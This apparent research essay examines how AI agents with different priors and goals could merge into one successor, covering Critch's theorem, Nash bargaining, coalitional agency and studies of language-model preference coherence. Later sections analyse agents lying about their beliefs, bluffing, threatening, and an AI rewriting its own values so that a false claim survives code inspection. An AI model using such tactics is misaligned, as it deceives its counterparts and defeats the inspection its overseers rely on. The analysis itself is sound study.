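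If the successor must respect the parties' agreements in both the real and the imagined cases, the impossibility result applies again. For two parties, Mongin found that in each state the successor must either adopt one party's probability for that state or have the same values there as both of them. With more parties, this holds only in states where their values are diverse enough, and Mongin gives a three-person example in which a real compromise is possible.

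Critch's successor avoids this second impossibility by breaking the method's assumption, since what it values in a given state depends on what its makers believed about that state. If Dick and Jane had both given E a 50% chance, E would have favoured neither of them, the weights would have stayed equal, and r would have been worth 0.25 whether or not E happened. Given their actual beliefs, r is worth 0.325 if E happens.

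Mongin thinks this counts against the whole approach. Mongin's observer is like an insurer who consults a panel of experts and wants a usable estimate of the risks. But the parties to a merger need a machine that chooses well by their own standards, and they don't need its beliefs to be neatly separate from its values.

### What the successor itself believes

It is hard to say what the successor's own probability for E is, because probabilities are usually inferred from an agent's bets, and the successor's bets imply different probabilities for different prizes. When the prize is the best reward, the successor values a bet on E like a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of winning. When the prize is r, the bet is worth 0.065 and r itself is worth 0.25, which implies a 26% chance. The gap is wider in the desert, where the successor acts as if the chance of groundwater were 75% when only telescopes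 are at stake and 20% when only trees are.

We might instead get a prior from the hidden coin. An agent that is unsure about the coin has a definite prior for everything else, namely the average of the parties' priors in proportion to their weights. Dai suggested this linear average in 2008 for a different purpose. But the average depends on the units of utility. Multiplying Dick's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten changes none of the successor's choices, but it changes the coin's odds from 1:1 to 1:10 and raises the average probability of E from 20% to 28%.

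To some extent this is true of any agent. Mongin notes that even if someone has state-independent utilities, their preferences also fit infinitely many other combinations of probabilities and state-dependent utilities. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) explains that these descriptions differ in which options they treat as having a constant value. To single out one state-dependent utility function, the paper had to introduce hypothetical options in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. Still, Dick's preferences have one description in which no reward changes its value with the state, and it is natural to treat the probabilities in that description as Dick's. The successor's preferences have no such description unless the successor copies one of the parties.

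If asked how likely groundwater is, this successor could report A's forecast, B's forecast and each party's track record. Its designers could also have it give a single official figure, but no single figure would explain all its choices.

Critch also considers treating the coin as a fact about which values are correct. The successor would then learn about morality by observing the world. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, because the fictional coin ties how the world works to what an agent ought to pursue, and philosophers usually keep the two apart. But many people feel that moral questions have right answers that experience can reveal. Critch suggests that if a person's mind works roughly like a compromise between several outlooks, a shift of weight from one to another might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

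### Whether good predictions should earn power

If A's guess opens the safe, we learn that A's prior was better on the subject of locks. A's goals now count for 18 times as much relative to B's as they did before, even though we have learned nothing about whether telescopes matter more than trees. Desai and colleagues call their result counter-intuitive for this reason. It makes sense for a machine to rely on the forecasts of whoever predicts best, but this machine must also give more weight to that party's goals.

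Critch replies that the parties would choose this themselves, in advance. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can ask for more weight if they appear and offer Bob more weight if they don't, and both will be pleased with the deal. A policy that leaves any such bet unmade isn't Pareto optimal, because making the bet would improve the policy for both of them. On this view, a rise in Alice's weight is her winnings from bets that Bob was happy to make, and it implies nothing about whose goals are better.

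The reply explains why two expected-utility maximisers would sign, but Critch doesn't claim the outcome would be good. Critch told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto optimality leads to and is not a recommendation, and that many bad outcomes could follow from it. The party with the less accurate beliefs loses a small bet at every step, possibly for ever, and it may have agreed to cooperate only because of those beliefs. In Critch's worst case, someone simply runs the formula, and people agree to a plan that ruins some of them even though it looked excellent to everyone.

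Critch sees a trade-off here between fairness and cooperation. If a plan leaves out improvements both parties would accept, one of them may find the plan worse than its outside option and walk away needlessly. If the outside option is war, walking away could be worse than an unfair merger. Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward people for knowing more, and that most people seem to put up with them. Critch was less sure that most people do, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests.

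An outside observer could also object that the cake bet is a clear case of spurious unanimity, since no single probability of red would lead both Alice and Bob to accept it. A successor with a compromise prior would refuse such bets, while Critch's makes every such bet it can. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper by Desai and colleagues, doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer deal to a more efficient one. That seems right about people, but an AI that cared about fairness could include it in its utility function, and the theorem would then apply to the new utilities.

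How far the weights shift depends on whether the losing party learns. Suppose an event happens on 60% of days, and A always gives it a 60% chance while B always gives it 50%. After 100 days the weights will have shifted by about 7.5 to 1 in A's favour, and after 500 days by more than 20,000 to 1. B would then have almost no influence because it made a rather small mistake and never learned from what it saw. If both parties instead start out unsure of the frequency and neither has ruled out the true one, their forecasts will converge and the weights will settle. In the groundwater example, if A and B agree on what each test result would mean, no number of tests can shift the weights by more than 75 to 20 in A's favour or 80 to 25 in B's.

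Certainty is more dangerous, because a party that loses all its weight cannot regain it through later evidence. In Dai's original story, each AI gives the other's guess no chance, so one success reduces the loser's weight to zero. Desai and colleagues saw the same thing in a small simulation, where one party lost all its weight after a single event it had thought impossible. Each party would accept this beforehand, because it expects to lose nothing by giving up everything in a situation it believes cannot arise. Parties that allow for errors in their own reasoning will seldom be that certain, and they lose less when they are wrong.

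The rule also treats luck, good judgement and private information alike. In the interview, Critch imagined agreeing to record a podcast without knowing, as the host did, that the recording company was careless about privacy. Such a deal rewards the host for keeping quiet. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the parties have already learned what they can from each other. Critch suggests that in practice a party might give up some of its starting weight in exchange for what the other knows. Parties might also misreport their beliefs, which complicates the bargaining over weights.

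Critch's theory has another gap, which concerns AIs in particular. It assumes the parties are ideal Bayesians, who change their minds only when they observe something, but people and computers also change their minds by thinking. Suppose the combination of the safe can be derived from the inscription on the plaque by a long calculation, which B finishes a week after the merger. B's opinion has changed although the successor has observed nothing new. Critch acknowledges that the theory does not handle such cases well, and it does not specify whether B's weight should depend on B's initial guess or on the one B would have reached with more time.

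## Reasons not to merge into a single maximiser

Critch's successor never overrides a preference its makers share, but it is still a single machine that holds everything they owned and maximises one total. Some writers think the parties should keep their interests separate, either within a coalition or by staying apart and trading. Some of their arguments concern only goals, so they would apply even to parties with the same prior.

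### Paperclips or staples

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs each need at least 60% of the universe, so at most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Ordinary trade doesn't help much, because neither has any use for less than 60%.

Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it made paperclips and an 89% chance if it made staples. A successor that weights the two goals equally would make only paperclips, because it is more likely to succeed at them, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses. If staples get more than about 50.3% of the weight, the successor would make only staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse.

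If they toss a coin for the successor's goal instead, the paperclip AI expects 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and the staple AI expects 0.445. Dai thought each AI would insist on a chance of success close to 50%. Readers later pointed out that this depends on how strong the AIs are. An AI with a 20% chance of winning a war should accept any lottery that gives it better odds.

The two AIs need a successor that ranks the coin toss above both of its outcomes, but a successor that maximises expected utility can't do this. It values the toss at the average of the values it assigns to paperclips and staples, which can't exceed the larger of the two. It may prefer a gamble between $0 and $2 to a certain $1, but not to a certain $2. With exactly the right weights, it would be indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss, but then the slightest advantage to paperclips or staples would decide its choice.

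### Giving up the independence axiom

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that a rational group may have such a ranking, and therefore rejects the axiom of independence. According to this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise A" to "C with probability p, otherwise B". The rationale is that C is equally likely in both gambles, so it should not affect which one the agent prefers.

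Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they will move there if he gets it. Garrabrant would judge each plan by a geometric average of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. With equal weights, this ranks plans by the product of the two. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 0.5 and Boston and California at 0.3 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.5 and California at 1.

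| Plan | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 0.286 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.270 |

With equal weights, the sum ranks Boston above Atlanta whether or not California is a possibility. The product ranks Boston higher when those are the only two cities, but ranks Atlanta higher when the choice is a fallback from California. This breaks the independence axiom, but Garrabrant thinks the couple have a good reason for it: Bob already does very well in the 80% of cases where the offer comes, so it is fair for Alice to get her way in the rest. Maximising the product also selects the coin toss for the paperclip and staple AIs, because the toss scores 0.45 × 0.445, or about 0.2, while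 either item alone scores 0.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Once the job falls through, a merchant could offer to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down, because they are still following the plan they chose before hearing the news. Gustafsson criticises this kind of resoluteness.

One reader objected that Bob should take Boston and compensate Alice, which would be better for both, but Garrabrant had assumed that efficient compensation was impossible. Another suggested keeping the axiom and making the job offer part of the outcome, so that living in Atlanta after losing the offer counts as better than just living in Atlanta. That works, but the couple's values would then depend on the odds. With the numbers above, the product is higher with Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of an offer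 is more than about 31%.

The couple could also get Garrabrant's plan from an ordinary weighted sum. If Alice has between 60% and 80% of the weight, California scores highest, then Atlanta, then Boston. They only have to choose the weights while California is still possible, and then keep them. In this example, Garrabrant's rule is more useful for choosing the weights than for replacing them. The paperclip and staple AIs are a harder case because they also need an actual coin.

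### Coalitions in place of a maximiser

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued more broadly against merging into a maximiser. His alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of smaller agents that continue to compete and cooperate inside it.

Ngo starts with two agents who value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to one of them, unless the weights are exactly balanced, in which case it doesn't care who gets the cake and the tiniest bribe would sway it. A critic replied that each agent would accept a successor that gives all the cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, because a 50% chance of slightly more than twice the cake is better than a guaranteed share. The critic added that if each extra slice mattered less than the one before, maximising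 the ordinary sum would split the cake. Ngo agreed with all this but thought that such deals fail as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal.

The parties can't foresee every situation the successor will face, so they can't check how a given set of weights will affect them. They also have to tell each other their utilities, and they may lie. Ngo concludes that they should bargain over a procedure for making decisions, and choose one that each party does best by following honestly. Economists call such procedures incentive-compatible. The best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. A coalition might also give each member sole charge of one type of decision, let the members vote, or draw lots to see who decides.

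Ngo suggests that the coalition form its beliefs through a prediction market, where members trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. The price of a contract serves as the coalition's probability for that event. Members would bid against each other for the right to carry out their plans and vote on values. Two AIs with different guesses about a safe's combination could join such a coalition without agreeing on a prior, because each could buy the right to try its own guess. The market would also make accurate forecasters richer, much as Critch's rule gives them more weight, and Ngo takes Critch's theorem as support for the idea. But Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative, and has not shown that such a coalition would act sensibly as a whole.

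### Whether a coalition wastes something

A commenter on Ngo's proposal defended the maximiser. Two AIs that merge should want a result on the Pareto frontier, because for any deal that falls short of it, some other deal is better for both. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Where the frontier curves, the right weights are enough to pick out a point. Where it is straight, as it is between paperclips and staples, the AIs toss a coin to decide which maximiser to build. A coalition that votes or holds auctions will therefore either match the result of some maximiser or leave both parties worse off than they could have been.

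Different priors complicate this reply. Critch's theorem implies that the successor's weights must then shift with the evidence, so the successor no longer has the ordinary design with one prior and fixed weights.

The coin toss may no longer be on the frontier either. Suppose the paperclip AI is 90% sure the next star they examine will be red, and the staple AI is 90% sure it won't. If they use the star's colour instead of a coin, with red favouring the paperclip AI, the paperclip AI expects 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the staple AI expects 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80, compared with about 0.45 each from the coin. The commenter is still right that a coalition could leave gains unclaimed, and the parties now have more to gain. But the successor must know each party's prior as well as its utility function to collect these gains, and a party could misreport either.

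Ngo replies that real parties usually can't reach the Pareto frontier. If a husband and wife each take some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which isn't Pareto optimal. Letting one of them decide everything while giving full consideration to the other's wishes would be Pareto optimal, but the other couldn't ensure that this consideration lasted. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. Parties can only build successors out of the agents they already have, and Ngo thinks they often can't build a fully consistent one without giving somebody unchecked power.

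Dai objected that two AIs could build the successor from scratch while both watched. Ngo accepted that this would help if the AIs' code contained explicit utility functions, but not if the AIs were neural networks that nobody could interpret. The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether one party could ever verify what the other is putting into the successor.

### Agents without a utility function or a prior

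Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems both assume that each party has a prior and a utility function. A neural network doesn't contain an explicit version of either. When Dai argued that AIs could merge their utility functions, a critic replied that AIs seemed increasingly unlikely to have explicit ones, and that without them the argument was not much better than saying that humans could merge theirs.

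Dai replied that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit statement of their values, because this protects them from manipulation and unintended changes and makes it easier to coordinate. Dai added that even without one, AIs could negotiate over a successor's values and build it together. This might be most like a couple having and raising children, though Dai expects AIs to find it much easier and cheaper. The theorem about Dick and Jane assumes Bayesian agents, so it wouldn't strictly apply to AIs that negotiate this way, but neither would Critch's guarantee that the result is Pareto optimal.

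Dai also thought that AIs with simple goals would have an advantage in both respects, and considered this bad news. If agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, humans and the AIs that serve them may rush to join the winning side by simplifying their own goals before they understand what those goals should be. Ngo partly agrees, but thinks that having goals others can read matters more for merging than having a utility function. Companies merge fairly easily because most of them aim at shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite kingdoms because the simple interests of the royals represented the complicated interests of their countries.

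### How coherent language models are

Today's models behave as if they had utility functions in some tests but not in others. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and checked their choices for cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

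Those choices had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when the task was to answer a question from Quora (a correlation of −0.67). For professional work tasks, the paper found no clear trend after excluding models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted a single ranking to part of each model's choices, and the ranking correctly predicted 94% of the rest. But Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman couldn't reliably get models to work harder by using these preferences as incentives.

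A ranking that fits one set of choices may also fail on slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements, wrote seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent agent should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. This standard is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 met it in 41% of the comparisons, and in 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini reached 74% with reasoning, so in this test more capable models were not always more coherent.

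The inconsistencies may have some structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked one model whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across seven models, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues describe such a model as a "parliament of thoughts", but don't claim to have found separate parts inside it. If the description is right, a party to a merger might already resemble one of Ngo's coalitions, and the other party would have to work out which of its rankings to use in bargaining. But some models also showed several rankings when comparing city populations, where only one ranking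 is correct, so the mixture doesn't always reflect different values.

An AI that negotiates for a human has the further problem of estimating that person's utilities. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied numerical judgements of this kind from six models, such as how much a person would pay for an item. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function could faithfully reproduce a model's answers.

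Models' probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges. In one answer, a model gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38% but gave the two combined 82%. At odds based on those figures, someone who bet on each range and against the combination would be certain to make money. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, which averaged 0.2% of the total stake for the most coherent model and 20% for the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the question could increase this profit tenfold. A model that answers like this may not have a single prior that its successor could inherit.

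To infer a utility function from an agent's choices, we also need to know its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely a patient was to be ill and whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they estimated how much worse each model seemed to consider a missed illness than a false alarm. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with these estimates, but the models described their own trade-offs poorly. Even an honest party to a merger might therefore misstate its utility function, and the other party would do better to study its decisions.

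### One agent for everyone or one agent each

If the parties stay separate, they have to keep dealing with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much they lose by this in 77 simulated scenarios where several users shared something scarce. The users were, for example, researchers sharing an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers who wanted their changes merged before a deadline, patients who needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or friends placing a joint food order or booking a trip. Either one agent (the coordinator) served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. In the main version of the test, the separate agents could exchange messages.

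The table gives results for two of the five models. For the computing budget and the code changes, it shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up a slot got a new one.

| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
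| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

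These results support Dai's view that separate agents lose a lot by having to coordinate, but they also suggest that agents can avoid much of the loss without merging. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader to the computing scenarios and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, although each user still had their own agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which did not receive those instructions, had a success rate of 84%.

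The experiment doesn't test a merger between agents with different priors. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so they differed in what their users wanted and what they had been told, but not in the beliefs they started from. The agents didn't design the coordinator or bargain over its weights, and none could refuse to be replaced by it. Paliskara and colleagues also scored the results by what happened to the group, whereas a party deciding whether to merge decides by what it expects beforehand. The two AIs with the safe would reject a coordinator that averaged their priors, even if both their guesses turned out to be wrong and the coordinator would have saved them $2.

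## How the parties would set the weights

Whichever successor the parties choose, they have to bargain over some number or rule before they build it. They have to agree on how much each party's beliefs count in the average if the successor uses a compromise prior, on a rule for unranked options if its preferences are incomplete, and on starting weights if its weights shift. *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* derives a weighted average of the members' expected utilities without first assuming that the group as a whole is rational, but the members still have to determine the weights.

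### The product of the gains

Economists usually answer such questions with a rule from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each party's gain is what it expects from a deal minus the value of its outside option, and the parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains. In the desert, the pipeline gives A and B a gain of 0.2 each, for a product of 0.04. The wells would leave B worse off than a fight, and adding even a small chance of wells to the deal lowers the product, so under Nash's rule the parties choose the pipeline.

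Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, reviews the conditions behind the rule. The deal must be Pareto optimal. It must not depend on the units in which either party measures utility. If the situation is symmetric, both parties must gain equally. Removing deals the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice.

The proof that these conditions lead to the product is short. Suppose we choose units in which each party gains exactly 1 from the deal with the largest product. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one would have a product above 1. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the situation would be symmetric, so the parties would choose a gain of 1 each. Removing the added deals doesn't change that choice, so the parties choose the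 deal with the largest product.

Parties with different beliefs can use Nash's rule, though he wasn't writing about them, because it needs only the utility that each party expects from each deal, and a party can work that out from its own beliefs. The statisticians Weerahandi and Zidek applied the rule this way in 1981. *Multi-Bayesian Estimation Theory* (De Waal, Groenewald and colleagues, 1984) develops the approach for a group of statisticians who have to agree on one estimate of an unknown quantity. Each judges a proposal by their own probabilities and utility function. De Waal and colleagues value Nash's rule partly because it doesn't require comparing the members' utilities, and they know of no satisfactory general method for doing that.

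The parties could still have disputes under this rule. A more general version puts an exponent on each party's gain, and a party with a larger exponent gets a better deal. Equal exponents seem natural for equally powerful parties, but a party could ask for a larger one if it thinks it has strengths that its outside option doesn't reflect.

### Bargaining over the cake

The example of Alice and Bob's robot, which bets on the color of a cake, shows how starting weights relate to Nash bargaining. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake is red, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. The table lists the robot's Pareto optimal policies, excluding lotteries between them, and the starting weights that lead to each.

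| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 (5%) | Bob gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (18%) | Split | Bob gets the cake | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (82%) | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 (95%) | Alice gets the cake | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Alice gets the cake | Alice gets the cake | 30 | 0 |

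The robot would do the same thing whether Alice's weight were 20% or 80%, so she and Bob would not need to argue over which to use. The choice of weights would matter more for a successor with many decisions to make, because each decision adds its own thresholds at which the successor's action changes. Even so, the parties would do better to compare the policies that different weights lead to than to argue about the weights.

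If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's rule selects (27, 27), where the first number is Alice's expected utility and the second is Bob's. Now suppose Alice would probably get the cake even without the robot, so her outside option is 25 and Bob's is 5. At (27, 27), their gains over these outside options are 2 and 22, with a product of 44. At (29, 18), they are 4 and 13, with a product of 52. A lottery between the two can give an even higher product. Along the line that joins them, Bob loses 4.5 for every 1 that Alice gains, so if Alice's gain over her outside option is x, Bob's is 31 − 4.5x. The product x(31 − 4.5x) is largest when x is 31/9, or about 3.4. Alice then expects 28.4 and Bob 20.5, which they achieve by giving the robot a 72% chance of following the policy worth (29, 18) and a 28% chance of following the one worth (27, 27).

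*Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) derives the weights that Nash's rule implies for experts who have the same values but different priors. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to their gain from a deal, and the same formula works when values differ. Here Alice gains about 3.4 and Bob about 15.5, so Alice's weight is 4.5 times Bob's, or 9/11 of the total. Her weight is larger because she has less to gain from a deal and so less reason to agree to one.

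At a weight of exactly 9/11, the robot is indifferent between the two policies and every lottery over them, so Alice and Bob have to specify a lottery as well as the weight. Critch lists this as an open problem, along with the risk that some tied policies leave a party below its outside option. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that the frontier is curved and each weight leads to a single point.

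### Whether the deal should involve a lottery

Peitler objects to Nash's rule because it can select a lottery over deals that it would not select separately. For example, if an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, the rule selects a coin toss, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Peitler proposes rescaling each party's utilities so that its outside option counts as 0 and its best available deal counts as 1, then choosing the deal with the highest sum.

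If Alice's outside option is worth 25 to her and Bob's is worth 5 to him, the best deal Bob would still accept is worth 29.7 to Alice, and the best deal Alice would still accept is worth 27.4 to Bob. After rescaling, the policy worth (27, 27) scores 0.42 + 0.98 = 1.40, and the one worth (29, 18) scores 0.85 + 0.58 = 1.43. Peitler's rule therefore selects the (29, 18) policy without a lottery.

Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Peitler replies that they may think so because people enjoy being treated equally in public, because a coin is the obvious way to break a tie, or because it restrains a biased arbitrator. Apart from these reasons, Peitler sees no case for giving up rationality to keep the coin. That may be right for an impartial arbitrator, but a merger doesn't have one. Bob has a reason to insist on the lottery, because he expects 20.5 with it and 18 without it. The parties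 can also run the lottery before they build the successor, as the paperclip and staple AIs could.

Strong disagreement can make lotteries hard to avoid even when the parties value outcomes in the same way. *Multi-Agent Predictors of an Exponential Interevent Time* (Van Eeden and Zidek, 2005) considers two agents, possibly robots, that have to agree on a prediction of how long they will wait for an event. Both have seen the same data and want an accurate prediction, but their priors differ. If their preferred estimates differ by a factor of less than about 5.8, they can always find a good compromise in between. If the estimates are far enough apart, both agents would consider some of the figures in the middle almost certainly wrong, and each would rather choose at random between more extreme ones. Van Eeden and Zidek consider such a lottery objectionable in practice, but they show that with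 enough shared data the estimates will almost certainly be close enough to make it unnecessary.

### Bargaining before or after the evidence

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that putting off bargaining until the parties know more can be worse for everyone. In their example, two experts can keep an existing medical treatment or adopt one of two new procedures. Suppose the first procedure gains 1 if theory 1 is true and loses 2 if theory 2 is true, while the second gains 1 if theory 2 is true and loses 2 if theory 1 is true. Each expert is 80% sure of a different theory, and either can veto a change. An upcoming trial has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct theory.

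If the experts bargain before the trial, under Nash's rule they agree to adopt whichever procedure the trial supports. This is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, whichever theory is true. If they wait and the trial supports theory 1, the second expert's probability for theory 1 rises only from 20% to 50%. The first procedure is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to this expert, who vetoes it. If the trial supports theory 2, the first expert vetoes the second procedure for the same reason. Either way, the experts keep the old treatment and gain nothing.

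The late bargain reacts too little to evidence because Nash's rule gives the most weight to whoever expects to gain least, which is often the expert who remains unconvinced by the evidence. The early bargain shifts the experts' weights when the result arrives, exactly as Critch's rule does. Before two AIs drill a test well, they should therefore agree on what the successor will do after each possible result. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo admit that planning for every possible result is often unrealistic. The early bargain also works only if the experts cannot reopen it once the result is in.

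### Lying about beliefs

Nash's theory assumes that the parties disclose their preferences completely and honestly. If their priors differ, they also have to disclose their beliefs, which gives them another opportunity to lie.

Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob still gives red a 10% chance, but Alice's true probability for red is 60%. The robot can only shift the weights by the probabilities Alice and Bob report. The table gives each option's score, with the highest in bold, and leaves out the starting weights because they are equal. For example, if Alice reports 60% and the tint is red, splitting the cake scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 14.

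| Alice's report | Tint | Alice gets the cake | Split | Bob gets the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% red | Red | **18** | 14 | 3 |
| 60% red | Green | 12 | 26 | **27** |
| 50% red | Red | **15** | 12 | 3 |
| 50% red | Green | 15 | **28** | 27 |

If Alice reports her beliefs honestly, she gets the whole cake on red and nothing on green, so she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. If she reports 50%, she gets the whole cake on red and half of it on green, so by her true beliefs she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Her misreport lowers Bob's expectation from 27 to 18.

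The lie works because Alice has more weight than she needs when the tint is red. She needs two-thirds of the total to get the whole cake, and her honest report gives her 86%. When the tint is green, she needs a third of the total to get half the cake, but her honest report gives her only 31%. Reporting 50% lowers her weight a little on red, where she can spare it, and raises it to 36% on green.

Nash's bargaining rule reduces the benefit of this lie but doesn't remove it. If neither party gets any cake without a deal, Alice gets a lottery worth 21 to her if she reports honestly and one worth 24 if she lies.

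Bob can lie too. Suppose Alice and Bob hold their original beliefs, where Alice gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, and each can report either their true probability or 50%.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27 for Alice, 27 for Bob | 18 for Alice, 29 for Bob |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 for Alice, 18 for Bob | 20 for each |

Alice does better by reporting 50% whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. If both lie, their reports match, so the robot always splits the cake and they lose the bet that made shifting weights attractive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if they both told the truth.

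A lie may hurt the liar more in a real merger, because the successor would keep using the false prior in every later decision it affected. The other party might also notice that the reported prior doesn't fit the liar's past behaviour. Critch thinks a satisfactory method should make it in each party's interest to be honest, or cope with such lies in some other way. He points to economists' work on incentive compatibility as a start, but doesn't offer a method.

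### Bluffs and threats

Critch also expects parties to exaggerate their outside options. Suppose Alice's true outside option is 20 and Bob's is 5. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives them 27 each. If Alice claims 25 and Bob believes her, she gets 28.4, as we calculated above.

She can lose the deal by exaggerating too much. No policy gives her more than about 29.7 while leaving Bob at least 5, so if she claims an outside option of 29.8, no deal seems possible and she ends up with 20. Moderate bluffs can also prevent a deal if both parties make them. If each claims 27.5, no policy appears to satisfy them both, although both would have accepted 27.

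A party can also threaten to make the other's outside option worse. De Waal and colleagues note that Nash's original theory excludes both bluffing and such threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. Suppose the true outside options are 25 for Alice and 5 for Bob, and Alice can credibly threaten to leave Bob with nothing if they fail to agree. Bob's outside option falls to 0, and the deal moves from (28.4, 20.5) to (29, 18). Alice gains from the threat without carrying it out. Two AIs that expected to negotiate a merger might therefore each invest in ways to harm the other, which would waste some of what the merger was supposed to save.

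### Changing one's own values to get a better deal

If each AI could inspect the other's code, it could catch a simple lie about values. Ngo pointed out that an AI could get around this by making the lie true. In Ngo's example, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a bluff, but the AI could then rewrite itself so that it really does get angry, and pass the inspection.

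Suppose that in the robot example, Alice is an AI that honestly reports a 60% chance of red. When the tint is green, the robot scores a split at 26 and giving Bob the cake at 27. Alice now changes her values so that getting no cake is worth −3 to her instead of 0. The score for giving Bob the cake falls to 27 − 0.4 × 3 = 25.8, so the robot splits the cake. Alice expects 26, just as she did when she lied about her beliefs. Since she now gets some cake whatever the tint, she never feels the anger.

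If the utilities are rescaled so that no cake always counts as 0 and a whole cake as 30, Alice can still get the same result by changing her utilities more. If she makes getting no cake worth −12, half a cake counts as about 22.9 after rescaling, and the robot again splits the cake on green.

Such a change has drawbacks. If the negotiations fail, Alice is left with the anger. If they succeed, the successor will go to great lengths to protect her from outcomes she originally didn't mind much, giving up things she wanted more. Ngo thought the benefits could still outweigh these drawbacks.

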